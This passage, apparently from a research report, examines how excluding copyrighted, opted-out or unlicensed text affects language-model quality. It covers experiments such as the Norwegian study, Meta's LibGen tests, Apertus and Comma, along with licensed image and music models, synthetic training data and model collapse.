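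The team continued training the basic model on separate collections to compare kinds of text. Newspapers raised its total score by 6.4% and non-fiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4% and translated books by about 1.1%. Newspapers helped mainly with Norwegian grammar and usage and with translation, but added almost nothing to the scores for world knowledge. This may be because they were more useful as a large supply of carefully edited Norwegian than as a store of facts.

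The result for fiction calls for some caution. The extra training covered about 40 billion tokens and used only one kind of text, so the model must have trained on the same 5.3 billion words of fiction several times over and on nothing else. It may have lost other abilities as a result. It did get better at producing varied and readable text, but the tests included hardly any creative writing, so a publisher of novels could fairly object that the study mostly measured abilities that novels aren't meant to teach.

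After seeing the results, some rightholders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, so the team removed about 1 billion words and trained replacements, which performed about as well as the originals. Removing one fortieth of the basic corpus evidently had little effect, even though 27 billion words of books and newspapers may have made a considerable difference.

### Meta's private tests of books

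Commercial developers run such experiments routinely, and the lawsuit over Meta's use of pirated books revealed a few of them. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a Business Insider article, describes two tests in which Meta replaced part of its training data with LibGen books and retrained Llama. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, improved by 4.5% when Meta added science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% when it added only fiction. Gains on SIQA, which covers everyday social situations, reached 5.5%.

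Nick Vincent, a computer scientist quoted in the article, cites a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. He says a model can know the answer for certain only if Tolkien's books are in its training data. But BoolQ normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question. Fiction may therefore have made Llama better at understanding a passage, and many other novels could probably have done that equally well.

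Fiction helped Llama but lowered the Norwegian model's total score. Both results could be right, since Meta mixed the novels with other text, while the Norwegian team used only fiction in its extra training. After training on fiction, the Norwegian model did slightly better on common-sense questions but worse on reading comprehension.

Meta's researchers had earlier reached a less favourable conclusion. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes an internal message about tests of LibGen fiction in December 2022, which found that the "upside from using these is negligible" while the legal limits were significant. Meta changed its mind a few months later. The brief is one side's account, and the authors suing Meta had reasons to argue both that books were valuable and that Meta could have managed without pirating them. They call books "highly valuable" as training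 data, but also say that piracy made Meta's models only "marginally better" than some competitors'.

Meta's licensing decisions may be more revealing than either claim. According to the brief, its engineers compared a publisher's catalogue with LibGen, found that LibGen already had 90% of it, and decided against the deal. In 2024, Meta planned to approach only the publishers with the most books missing from its pirated collection. The company was valuing each catalogue by what it would add to the text Meta already had.

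### Averages and rare knowledge

An average score can hide a serious loss. Suppose 1% of a test's questions depend on a particular source, and without it the model's accuracy on those questions falls from 80% to 30%. The average falls by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but someone who uses the model for those questions would find it almost useless.

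The results broadly fit this picture. Removing opted-out English websites from the training data barely changed general scores, while the clearest gains from restricted text were in recalling obscure books and in a new Norwegian model. The medical result is also consistent with this picture but much less certain. A source's rarity also seems to matter more than its prestige, since a forgotten novel has fewer substitutes than The New York Times.

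To measure what a model loses when sites opt out, a developer needs to ask it about the missing material. A company selling a medical assistant could choose rare conditions that only the opted-out sites cover in detail, check that no reprints remain in the corpus, and test the model on those conditions. If it asked only about common illnesses, it would probably find no loss, because thousands of other pages describe them.

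Most of these experiments removed text whose owners had refused or might refuse its use, but a stricter law could require permission in advance. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5 billion web images. Fewer than 0.01% had a clear licence for unrestricted use, which would leave under 500,000 images. Keeping only these would also severely bias what the dataset shows, whereas an opt-out system distorts it less. Shcherbakov and colleagues didn't train models on the filtered versions, so they didn't measure how much worse an image generator would become. Still, results from opt-out experiments can't be used to predict the effect of a permission rule that removes almost everything.

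### Why larger models may react differently

Tests on small models may underestimate the loss because small models can't store many rare facts. Jia and Nagaraj found no benefit from Books3 in the smaller Llama model but a measurable one in the larger. On the questions about New York Times articles, Fan and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models did little better than guessing, while GPT-4o got 89.8% right without being shown the articles. GPT-4o may have learned the facts in training or worked out the answers from general knowledge, but either way a small model's score is a poor guide to what GPT-4o would lose.

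The amount of training also matters. Fan and colleagues' short runs used 100 billion tokens from a corpus of trillions, so neither model came close to running out of text. Removing 8% changed the mix of text but not the amount each model read. A frontier developer uses far more of the available text and may have to repeat scarce material. The same opt-outs could leave it with fewer different documents about rare subjects, as well as a slightly different mix.

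But there are reasons to expect a smaller loss at the frontier. A large model memorises more readily, so it may learn a fact from a single surviving reprint when a small model would need to see that fact many times. Frontier developers also have more sources, including licensed collections and text written by other models. In Fan and colleagues' results, the gap on factual questions was smaller after the long run than after the short one, and the Norwegian study found almost no gap when it started from a model already trained on a lot of text. So a loss of one point in a small model could just as well disappear in a large one as grow to several points.

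The companies that train frontier models could answer much of this. One Meta engineer mentioned running more than 100 such tests while developing Llama 4 and earlier models, according to *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models*. Vincent thinks Meta doesn't publish the results partly because they would strengthen copyright owners' case for payment, since an owner who knew how much its books had improved a model could use that to set a price.

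## Building a model only from open or licensed data

Removing one source from the training data shows what it adds to a model that still has everything else. Some teams have gone further and trained whole models only on permitted text. They decide what counts as permission, trace each document to someone entitled to give it, and delete text that owners have since withdrawn. They then look for other permitted text to fill the gaps and compare the finished model with others that had a similar amount of training.

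### Choosing what counts as permission

The strictest standard for training data allows only works in the public domain, meaning their copyright has expired or never existed. A looser standard also allows works under open licences such as Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), which lets anyone reuse a work for any purpose if they credit the author. Developers can also pay owners for the right to use their text. The loosest standard allows anything on the public web unless its owner has opted out.

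The choice of which licences to accept can greatly change a corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) includes text under CC BY-SA, a "share-alike" licence that requires adapted versions to carry the same terms, so it can include Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It excludes text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. An earlier corpus, KL3M, also excluded share-alike text and ended up with almost nothing but government documents.

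Whether an owner's silence counts as permission matters even more. The team behind the Swiss Apertus models compared two rules for filtering MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of the collection, while keeping only sites in the team's existing database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. Most of that difference comes from sites that nobody had checked, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the owners objected.

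Licensing contracts can fill gaps in open data, but they usually make the model less open. The German model Soofi S includes a licensed news archive that its developers can't pass on. Droste and colleagues point out that it still meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which allows training data that developers document but can't share. It fails stricter European proposals that would require every training token to be redistributable by anyone. The Dutch project GPT-NL also trains its model on both a public collection and a private one that owners licensed specifically to GPT-NL, according to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026). Another Dutch developer could download the public collection but would have to negotiate for the private one.

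### Tracing a document to its owner

Licence labels are often wrong. Someone who doesn't own a work can repost it with an open licence attached, a problem known as licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues left out several well-known collections because they couldn't be confident that the licence information came from the copyright holders. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a dataset labelled GPL-3.0, which permits commercial use, although the English dataset it is based on is licensed for non-commercial use only. The Agaram team released its model for commercial use anyway, arguing that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data, but the team admits that the law on this is unsettled.

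A genuine licence may also not cover all the text it appears to cover. A Creative Commons notice on a web page, for example, may apply to one photograph and none of the text. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl archives for such notices, then checked by hand the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where everything had a Creative Commons licence. They also warn that a collection's licence may not cover the works in it. FineWeb's open licence covers the collection as a whole, but the copyright in each page stays with whoever wrote it.

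A model trained on permissively licensed data can still depend on data of uncertain origin or licence if it was built from another model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model whose developer kept one version private because its training data included 1,226 medical articles without a suitable licence. The released version was limited to permissively licensed articles only in its final stage of training. It started from an earlier model trained on abstracts whose licences the developer hadn't checked individually, and the base model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, whose full training data isn't public.

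Even correct licensing information can go out of date. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) cites a Finnish news archive whose licence for full-text use ended in February 2025, and a collection of books that its distributor withdrew after reports of copyright infringement. A developer can respond to such changes only if it knows exactly what it trained on. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, includes a table giving the basis of each document's rights. The Apertus team had to restart one training run partly because of poor records. Its datasets were scattered across personal folders with no single list, so the run had silently left out high-quality English web text, mathematics and code.

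Some developers exclude text whose legal status is unclear, however good it is. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. One practitioner, who works on language models, required permissive licences or explicit contracts, saying "we only include in our LLM data that has checked all these boxes". The same person complained of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data", which could bring work to a halt. This is one person's account, and the automotive engineers in the study cared more about whether their data was well calibrated and representative. Still, it suggests that requiring clear legal status excludes a lot of text that nobody has forbidden, because checking it would take too long.

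### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) treated web data as usable unless the site had opted out. Its filter, similar to the one Fan and colleagues tested, covered the million English and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site's robots.txt file blocked content in January 2025, the filter removed that content from every crawl back to 2013. It treated sites as usable if their robots.txt file couldn't be retrieved. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the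 multilingual ones.

The report sometimes misleadingly calls the result "permissively-licensed". The code has permissive licences, but most of the rest is ordinary web text whose owners haven't refused. Very little of that text would meet Kandpal and colleagues' standard. The filter also works by domain, so it can miss reprints on other sites, as it did in Fan and colleagues' tests.

The team separately reduced the risk that the models would reproduce protected text. They used a method called Goldfish loss, which does not train the models to predict about 2% of the tokens, so the models never learn to predict a passage in full. To test this, the team planted public-domain book passages in the training data. The models rarely reproduced these word for word, even when a passage appeared 128 times.

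Meta's Llama 3.1 is a useful comparison because it comes in the same two sizes and was trained on about as many tokens, so it took a similar amount of computation. The table shows Hernández-Cano and colleagues' results before post-training. The third column averages seven tests of knowledge, five of them about particular regions and cultures. MMLU is a widely used exam of academic and professional subjects.

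| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |

The smaller Apertus is about as good as the smaller Llama, even though Meta also had pirated books to train on. The larger Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, is more than ten points behind the larger Llama on MMLU. If missing data were the main reason, the smaller Apertus would probably have fallen behind too, since its data went through the same filters. Xu and colleagues later concluded that the larger model's learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, had probably been too low. A lack of rare facts in the training data may still explain part of the gap, since the larger model could have stored more of them.

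### Comma and the Common Pile

Kandpal and colleagues set a much stricter standard for the Common Pile, which contains only openly licensed and public-domain text. It holds about 8 terabytes from 30 sources. These include:

- 6.3 million research papers from one source alone;
- about 260,000 digitised old books from two American collections;
- 6.7 million American court cases;
- patents, parliamentary debates and documents from US government agencies;
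- openly licensed program code and discussions about it;
- transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

There is also some web text, but little of what people write on their own sites has an open licence.

This data gives a model an odd picture of the world. Patents are the second-largest source, and when the team collected its data, books were generally in the public domain in the United States only if they were published before 1929. The problem is worse in smaller languages. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about a hundredth of what each Apertus model trained on. The Polish corpus in *Wieszcz-XIX* has 3.1 billion words and stops before 1918. Its creators wanted models limited to that period, but anyone building a general Polish assistant would need another source of text from the last hundred years.

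Kandpal and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by changing how often each source appeared in the training data. They trained a small model on each of the larger sources, then gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. They assumed that the smaller sources were good and repeated them about six times. They used this mix to train two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

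The first version of Comma beat models of the same size trained on 1 trillion tokens of unlicensed text, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests. It did especially well on MMLU and on hard science questions, and won by a wide margin at programming. It lost on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation continues, and on PIQA, which asks about practical tasks such as how to use household objects. These results fit the contents of the Common Pile, Comma's training data, which has plenty of research papers and code but few personal blogs and little text about hobbies or sport. Earlier research had linked those kinds of text to good HellaSwag scores.

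The version of Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2 and two other models trained with equal compute. But Kandpal and colleagues had run through the same data mix about twice, so some sources appeared up to 16 times in its training. They expect a mix designed for the longer run to do better.

These comparisons make open data look somewhat better than it is, because the rival models date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since got better at selecting web text. In a smaller experiment that avoids this problem, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Comma mix beat three earlier openly licensed corpora on every test, but FineWeb, a modern web collection, produced the best model on most tests. The model trained on Comma's mix came first on MMLU and the ARC science questions, but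 was significantly worse at common-sense reasoning. With the amount of training held equal, an open-licence rule therefore appears to reduce a model's everyday knowledge more than its academic knowledge.

The team left the Winogrande benchmark out of its tests to keep them fair, because an openly licensed collection in the training mix contained it. Such collections often include published benchmarks, so developers who use them have to check for overlap before trusting a score.

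### The 2026 successors

TinyComma, a smaller relative of Comma that appeared in February 2026, has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that TinyComma beat other open models of its size in the paper's tests, but not the larger Comma. TinyComma helps keep a stronger model, trained on riskier data, from reproducing protected text. The stronger model's word choices are allowed to stray only so far from TinyComma's. A model trained on permitted text can therefore be useful even if it is too weak to serve as a chatbot itself.

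Apertus 1.5, dated July 24, 2026 (CSCS, 2026), allows a more direct comparison with current models. The team trained the smaller of the original models on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more, and added images and audio. It tested each new text source by substituting it for 30% of the data in the final stage of a small training run, and added only the sources that improved the results.

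The table shows Xu and colleagues' scores before post-training. The last column averages eight tests. The MMLU scores differ from those in the earlier table because the team let the models reason before answering.

| Model | MMLU | Reasoning, mathematics and code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 59.3 | 34.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 62.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 45.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 59.4 | 54.8 |
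| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 61.8 | 42.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 84.9 | 82.8 |

The smaller Apertus gained 19 points on reasoning, mathematics and code while still respecting opt-outs. In the last of the three main training stages, the team raised the share of mathematics and code from 15% to 41% of the text and added some worked instructions. The original model's weakness in these subjects therefore came largely from its mix of training text. Other models wrote or translated some of the new text, though, and Kandpal and colleagues had avoided such text because its legal status is unclear.

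Qwen3.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, is far ahead of Apertus at both sizes. Differences in training explain some of the gap. The previous generation, Qwen3, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the smaller Apertus 1.5 was trained on in total. Data restrictions can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B had no such restrictions and is even further behind Qwen3.5 than Apertus 1.5 is.

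The comparison with Olmo 3 also suggests that method matters. The larger Apertus scored lower than the larger Olmo, despite using about six times as much computation, as roughly estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens. Both teams publish their data, so secret sources can't explain the difference. The gap was wider after post-training, when Apertus 1.5 70B, allowed to reason at length, got 27.9% of problems right on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 80.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B.

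The smaller Apertus model scored 87.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, after post-training, ahead of Qwen3.5 9B at 84.3%. Before post-training, it averaged 49.5 on a group of multilingual tests, slightly ahead of Qwen at 48.3.

Users of Apertus report a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), the technology company Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translation, and the Swiss canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents. The digital agency Liip had not used it for clients because its answers strayed too often from the sources it was given. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that data restrictions do affect performance. The results for Comma support his claim on everyday knowledge, but much of Apertus's weakness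 in mathematics and reasoning seems to come from how the team trained it. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), project co-leader Imanol Schlag says the aim is not to compete with private companies' frontier models.

### Images, music and video

Permission may have a bigger effect outside text. If a newspaper refuses permission, a developer can usually find the same facts on other sites, but a singer's voice exists only in her recordings and in imitations of them. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style, but a model still needs examples to learn one. Ownership is also more concentrated in music than in text. Universal, Sony and Warner control most of the market for recorded music, so a developer loses a large part of popular music if one of them refuses.

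Opt-outs are also harder to apply to images, because a picture's web address often points to a hosting service rather than the site that published it. Xu and colleagues could check robots.txt only where a dataset had kept the address of the original page. For the rest, they recorded that filtering by site was technically impossible.

Licensed data can be enough to train a model that generates ordinary pictures. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator, launched in March 2023, on pictures from its own stock library and on openly licensed and public-domain work. It could use the library because photographers and illustrators had granted it broad rights when they uploaded their pictures. Adobe also promises to cover certain copyright claims against business customers, an offer that companies training on scraped images can't easily match.

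The origins of Firefly's training data were less clean than Adobe's marketing suggested. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some by Midjourney, which artists had sued over its training data. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe's stock library. Adobe had the uploaders' permission, but the generators that made the images may have been trained on work used without permission.

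Openly licensed images can also be enough to train an image generator whose average quality is good by the standards of 2023. CommonCanvas, a family of image generators, drew on a collection that Kandpal and colleagues put at about 70 million Creative Commons images. Its developers reported that people rated the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, which had trained on far more images scraped from the web. This doesn't extend to depicting recognisable people and brands. Getty Images kept its news photographs out of the training data for its own generator and designed the tool not to depict real public figures.

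Video developers have started to take this approach too. In July 2025 the startup Moonvalley released Marey, a video model it said it had trained only on licensed footage. Independent researchers can rarely compare such a model with one of equal size trained on scraped video, because developers seldom publish enough information.

In music, licensing has changed the products. In June 2024, the three big record companies sued the makers of two popular song generators, Suno and Udio, accusing them of training on recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Suno and Udio the next month. The table gives the main terms of two of these agreements.

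| Agreement | Downloads | Artists and voices | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | Songs must stay inside Udio's service | Artists choose whether to take part | New licensed service planned for 2026 |
| Warner and Suno | Only for paying users, normally with a monthly limit | Artists opt in to the use of their names, voices and songs | Licensed models planned for 2026, with the old ones to be retired |

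Udio switched off downloads when it announced the deal, then reopened them for 48 hours after customers complained that they couldn't retrieve songs they had already made. A music generator without downloads may sound as good as before, but it is much less useful to someone who wants background music for a film.

The limits on downloads protect the record companies from the kind of competition that Judge Chhabria described in *Kadrey*. If listeners can't download generated songs and upload them to Spotify, the songs are less likely to displace human recordings there. A licensed service could offer a famous singer's voice without the risk of a lawsuit that an unlicensed one would face, but only if the singer agrees. Its catalogue therefore depends on individual artists as well as on the labels. Warner's deal with Suno didn't include Universal or Sony, which continued their lawsuit against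 Suno.

The Suno agreement goes further than Anthropic's settlement with authors, which left the existing models in use. Suno has to replace models trained on a wide range of recordings with ones trained on music it has licensed. If the new models are worse at some genres, that would be much more direct evidence of the missing recordings' value than anything in the contracts.

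## Replacing closed text with generated text

A developer that can't use a source, or doesn't want to pay for it, can have a model write a replacement. The Soofi and Apertus teams both filled gaps in their training data this way. Generated text is a good substitute for missing explanations or worked solutions but a poor one for missing facts, because the model that writes it also needs a source for those facts.

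Developers generate training text in three main ways. They rephrase existing text, have a model write new text from a prompt or a few facts, or distil a stronger model by training on its outputs. The methods overlap, since a strong model's solution to an invented maths problem is both new text and distillation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, sorts training data by how much of it existed beforehand. It counts augmented web pages and generated solutions to existing problems as semi-synthetic, and tasks invented along with their solutions as fully synthetic.

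### Rephrasing existing text

To rephrase a web page, a developer gives it to a model with an instruction such as "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial". The developer then discards incomplete or faulty outputs and usually mixes the rest with ordinary web text for training.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared instructions by rephrasing about 10.5 billion tokens of educational web pages with each one. A small model with 1 billion parameters did the rephrasing, and the researchers then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on the results. The table gives the trained models' average scores on 12 tests.

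| Format of the rephrased text | Half rephrased, half original pages | Rephrased text only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maths problems | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Tables | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 | 12.3 |

The original pages alone scored 11.8, and DCLM, the best web collection in the comparison, scored 13.8. Repeating a run with a different random seed typically changed the score by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The tutorials' lead over DCLM could therefore be chance, but the gains over the original pages are much too large to be explained by chance.

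The gains varied by test. With a better rephrasing model, the table format scored almost 19 points above DCLM on a test of finding answers in a passage. Some of that gain may come from the format itself, because the instruction for tables also requires a question and its answer. On HellaSwag, the test of how everyday situations continue, the table format scored 7.7 and DCLM scored 9.3. Comma was weak on the same test, so rephrasing is unlikely to give a model trained on open data the everyday knowledge it lacks.

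Rephrasing is better at turning poor text into useful text. When the team replaced half of its educational pages with rephrased low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. A developer that can't license well-edited text may therefore get some of the same benefit by rephrasing low-quality text it already has.

Rephrasing text is also cheap. Niklaus and colleagues found that rephrasing models with more than 1 billion parameters were rarely worth the extra cost. They produced a dataset of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of chip time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the chip time would cost roughly $30,000, or 6 cents per million tokens, compared with around $38,000 per million tokens for HarperCollins's licence. However, a publisher's book may contain information that no amount of rephrased web text contains.

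### Writing new text from prompts or facts

A model asked for a programming exercise a million times will produce many near-copies of the same exercise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes how the team avoided this by building each request from random parts: one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures, a snippet of real code for inspiration, and settings such as difficulty and field of application. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then wrote an exercise for each request and solved it in a separate step. The resulting 259 million exercises rarely shared much wording.

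A model that writes from a prompt alone can use only what it learned in training, and may invent the rest. A developer can reduce that risk by supplying the facts. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about each passage, varying their style and difficulty. Another received the question, the passage and a related passage, and wrote an answer with its reasoning.

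The team then tested whether a model trained on SYNTH could answer questions beyond those articles. On subjects the articles covered, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims were right. On 600 other Wikipedia subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims were right. A web-trained model with the same number of active parameters declined 7% of the time on those 600 subjects and got 81% right. Part of the difference in refusals comes from SYNTH's design, since a fifth of its questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. Even so, the results are direct evidence that generating more text from the same articles doesn't add the facts they leave out.

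SYNTH's usefulness for general training is less clear. The Pleias team reports that a model trained on it beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. But when Niklaus and colleagues tested SYNTH, it scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. They used different tests and trained for a much shorter time, which may explain some of the disagreement.

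Generation can also produce more training text from a small specialist source. The Pleias team generated 460 million tokens from about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles. Further training on this text raised a model's score on a telecommunications quiz from 41.6% to 56.7%. A model could similarly turn the turbine manual into thousands of questions and worked repairs, but only if its developer had the manual. Cheap generation might therefore raise what a developer is willing to pay for a short, rare source.

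### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, generates answers to a set of prompts, ideally with its reasoning included. The developer then trains another model, the student, to predict those answers token by token. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which provides more information per example.

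Worked reasoning is especially useful to generate because people rarely write down every step. The K2 team gave about 250 million maths problems to GPT-OSS-120B and to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and kept 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions without checking whether the answers were right. *K2-Horizon* argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would waste good training material. This argument applies to pretraining, whereas later stages can reward only the answers that pass an automatic check.

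In an experiment with SYNTH, the Pleias team separated the effect of reasoning traces from that of knowledge. The traces came from a model that had learned to write them from a stronger one. When the team removed the traces and kept the questions and answers, the accuracy of the model trained on the data fell from 24.3% to 22.0% on open-ended tasks, but its average on tests of factual recall fell by only half a point.

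Distillation can still pass on facts that the teacher learned in training. If the teacher trained on a closed archive, its answers may contain information from that archive, and the student may learn it even though the student's developer never had a copy. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and it can't learn about events after the teacher's training ended unless someone adds newer text.

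### How much generated text helps

The largest controlled study is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Meta and universities trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixes of web and generated text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model better predicts text it hasn't seen. With plenty of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

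Kang and colleagues found that models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from web text, and did clearly worse with generated textbooks alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Niklaus and colleagues instead found gains at every share they tried from 10% to 90%, with the best results between 60% and 80%. One likely reason for the difference is that Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict natural text, while Niklaus and colleagues mostly tested models with questions and answers, which rephrased text often resembles. Kang and colleagues also used unfiltered web text as their comparison, so ordinary cleaning of that text might have produced some of the same speed-up.

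Recent open models are trained on trillions of tokens of generated text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion generated tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased from web text. The K2 team used about 10 trillion generated tokens in a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion. The table lists the main datasets the team generated.

| Generated text | How the K2 team made it | Tokens |
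|---|---|---:|
| Maths solutions | Two open-weight models solved existing problems | 1.2 trillion |
| Study guides and dialogues | A model rewrote maths solutions in other forms | 2.1 trillion |
| Programming exercises with solutions | A model wrote exercises and solved them, with or without showing its reasoning | 1.6 trillion |
| Plans, arguments and other documents | A model answered questions using eight retrieved web documents | 3.2 trillion |

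The K2 team also had to decide how much ordinary web text to keep. In test models with 1.5 billion parameters, a mix with more maths and instruction-style text averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 36.6 for a mix with more web text (a category that included some rewritten pages). But the team forecast that in a model of about 31 billion parameters, the web-heavy mix would score higher, at 57.4 compared with 55.1. The team adopted a version of the web-heavy mix, so nobody has checked the forecast for the maths and instruction mix at full size.

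Kang and colleagues similarly found that a high share of generated text in the training data harmed larger models more than smaller ones. Experiments with small models may therefore overestimate how much real text a frontier developer could do without.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) made the idea widely known. In it, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argued that rare content disappears first.

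Suppose a medical corpus contains 100 documents: 90 about flu, 9 about asthma and 1 about a rare disease. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, choosing each subject at random. The chance that none of them covers the rare disease is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on the new documents, it cannot learn about the disease, and neither can later models trained the same way. After five generations, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 73%. Flu is very unlikely to vanish in so few generations.

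Real models also make learning errors, which can add false content as well as remove true content. Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a series of small language models, the first on Wikipedia articles and each later one on text generated by the model before it. Later models became worse at predicting the original articles and sometimes wrote text that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly.

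The main reply is that developers don't throw away their old data. Suppose the developer in the example keeps the 100 original documents and adds 100 generated ones each generation. If none of the first new batch covers the rare disease, the disease's share falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the next model can still train on the original document. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and later theoretical work mostly supports it. *Model non-collapse* (2025) shows that, for simple distributions like this one, collapse doesn't happen as long as every batch has some minimum chance of including real samples.

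*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also that some models collapse severely even when data accumulates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic and cites work in which even a small share of generated data caused collapse.

Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. One counts any loss of performance as collapse, while another requires the loss to grow without limit, so the same experiment can meet the first definition but not the second. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, mainly because many of the studies assume that developers delete all earlier data, but they still take the loss of rare content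 seriously.

Kang and colleagues' results fit this more moderate view. Over one generation, they saw no degradation from rephrased text, but mixes with generated textbooks showed some of the patterns that research on model collapse predicts. They didn't test what happens over many generations. That question is becoming more practical, because K2's maths solutions came partly from Qwen3, whose own training data included generated text.

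Repetition is a more immediate problem. In a sample of 1,000 maths problems rephrased by a Qwen model, Niklaus and colleagues found that 115 began with the same text. For another model, SmolLM2, the most common opening appeared only three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better, even though a third of its solutions were incomplete. The K2 team had to remove the phrase "Good luck!", which ended 73% of its programming exercises.

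Developers can manage these problems if they have enough varied real text to mix in. But collapse mostly affects rare knowledge, which a model also loses when the only site that covers a subject opts out. Generated text is therefore least reliable as a substitute for closed text on subjects that few other sources cover.

### Whether legal and price pressure is the cause

Developers began using much more generated text at about the same time as authors were suing them and websites were blocking their crawlers, and these pressures may have caused the increase. *It's All Training* describes synthetic data as one way AI labs have responded to site owners' countermeasures against scraping. Fast Company Middle East quotes Ed Newton-Rex, whose nonprofit certifies AI companies that respect creators' rights, as saying that developers are "butting up against the limits of legitimately accessible training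 data".

There are at least three other explanations, and each has more direct evidence behind it.

The K2 team graded 6.75 trillion tokens of web text and built its training subsets from the two highest grades, which held about 1.9 trillion. It could collect much more text than it considered good enough. Opt-outs may have contributed to the shortage of good text, since news, health and science sites opt out more than most, but they can't explain why so much of the remaining web is poor training material.

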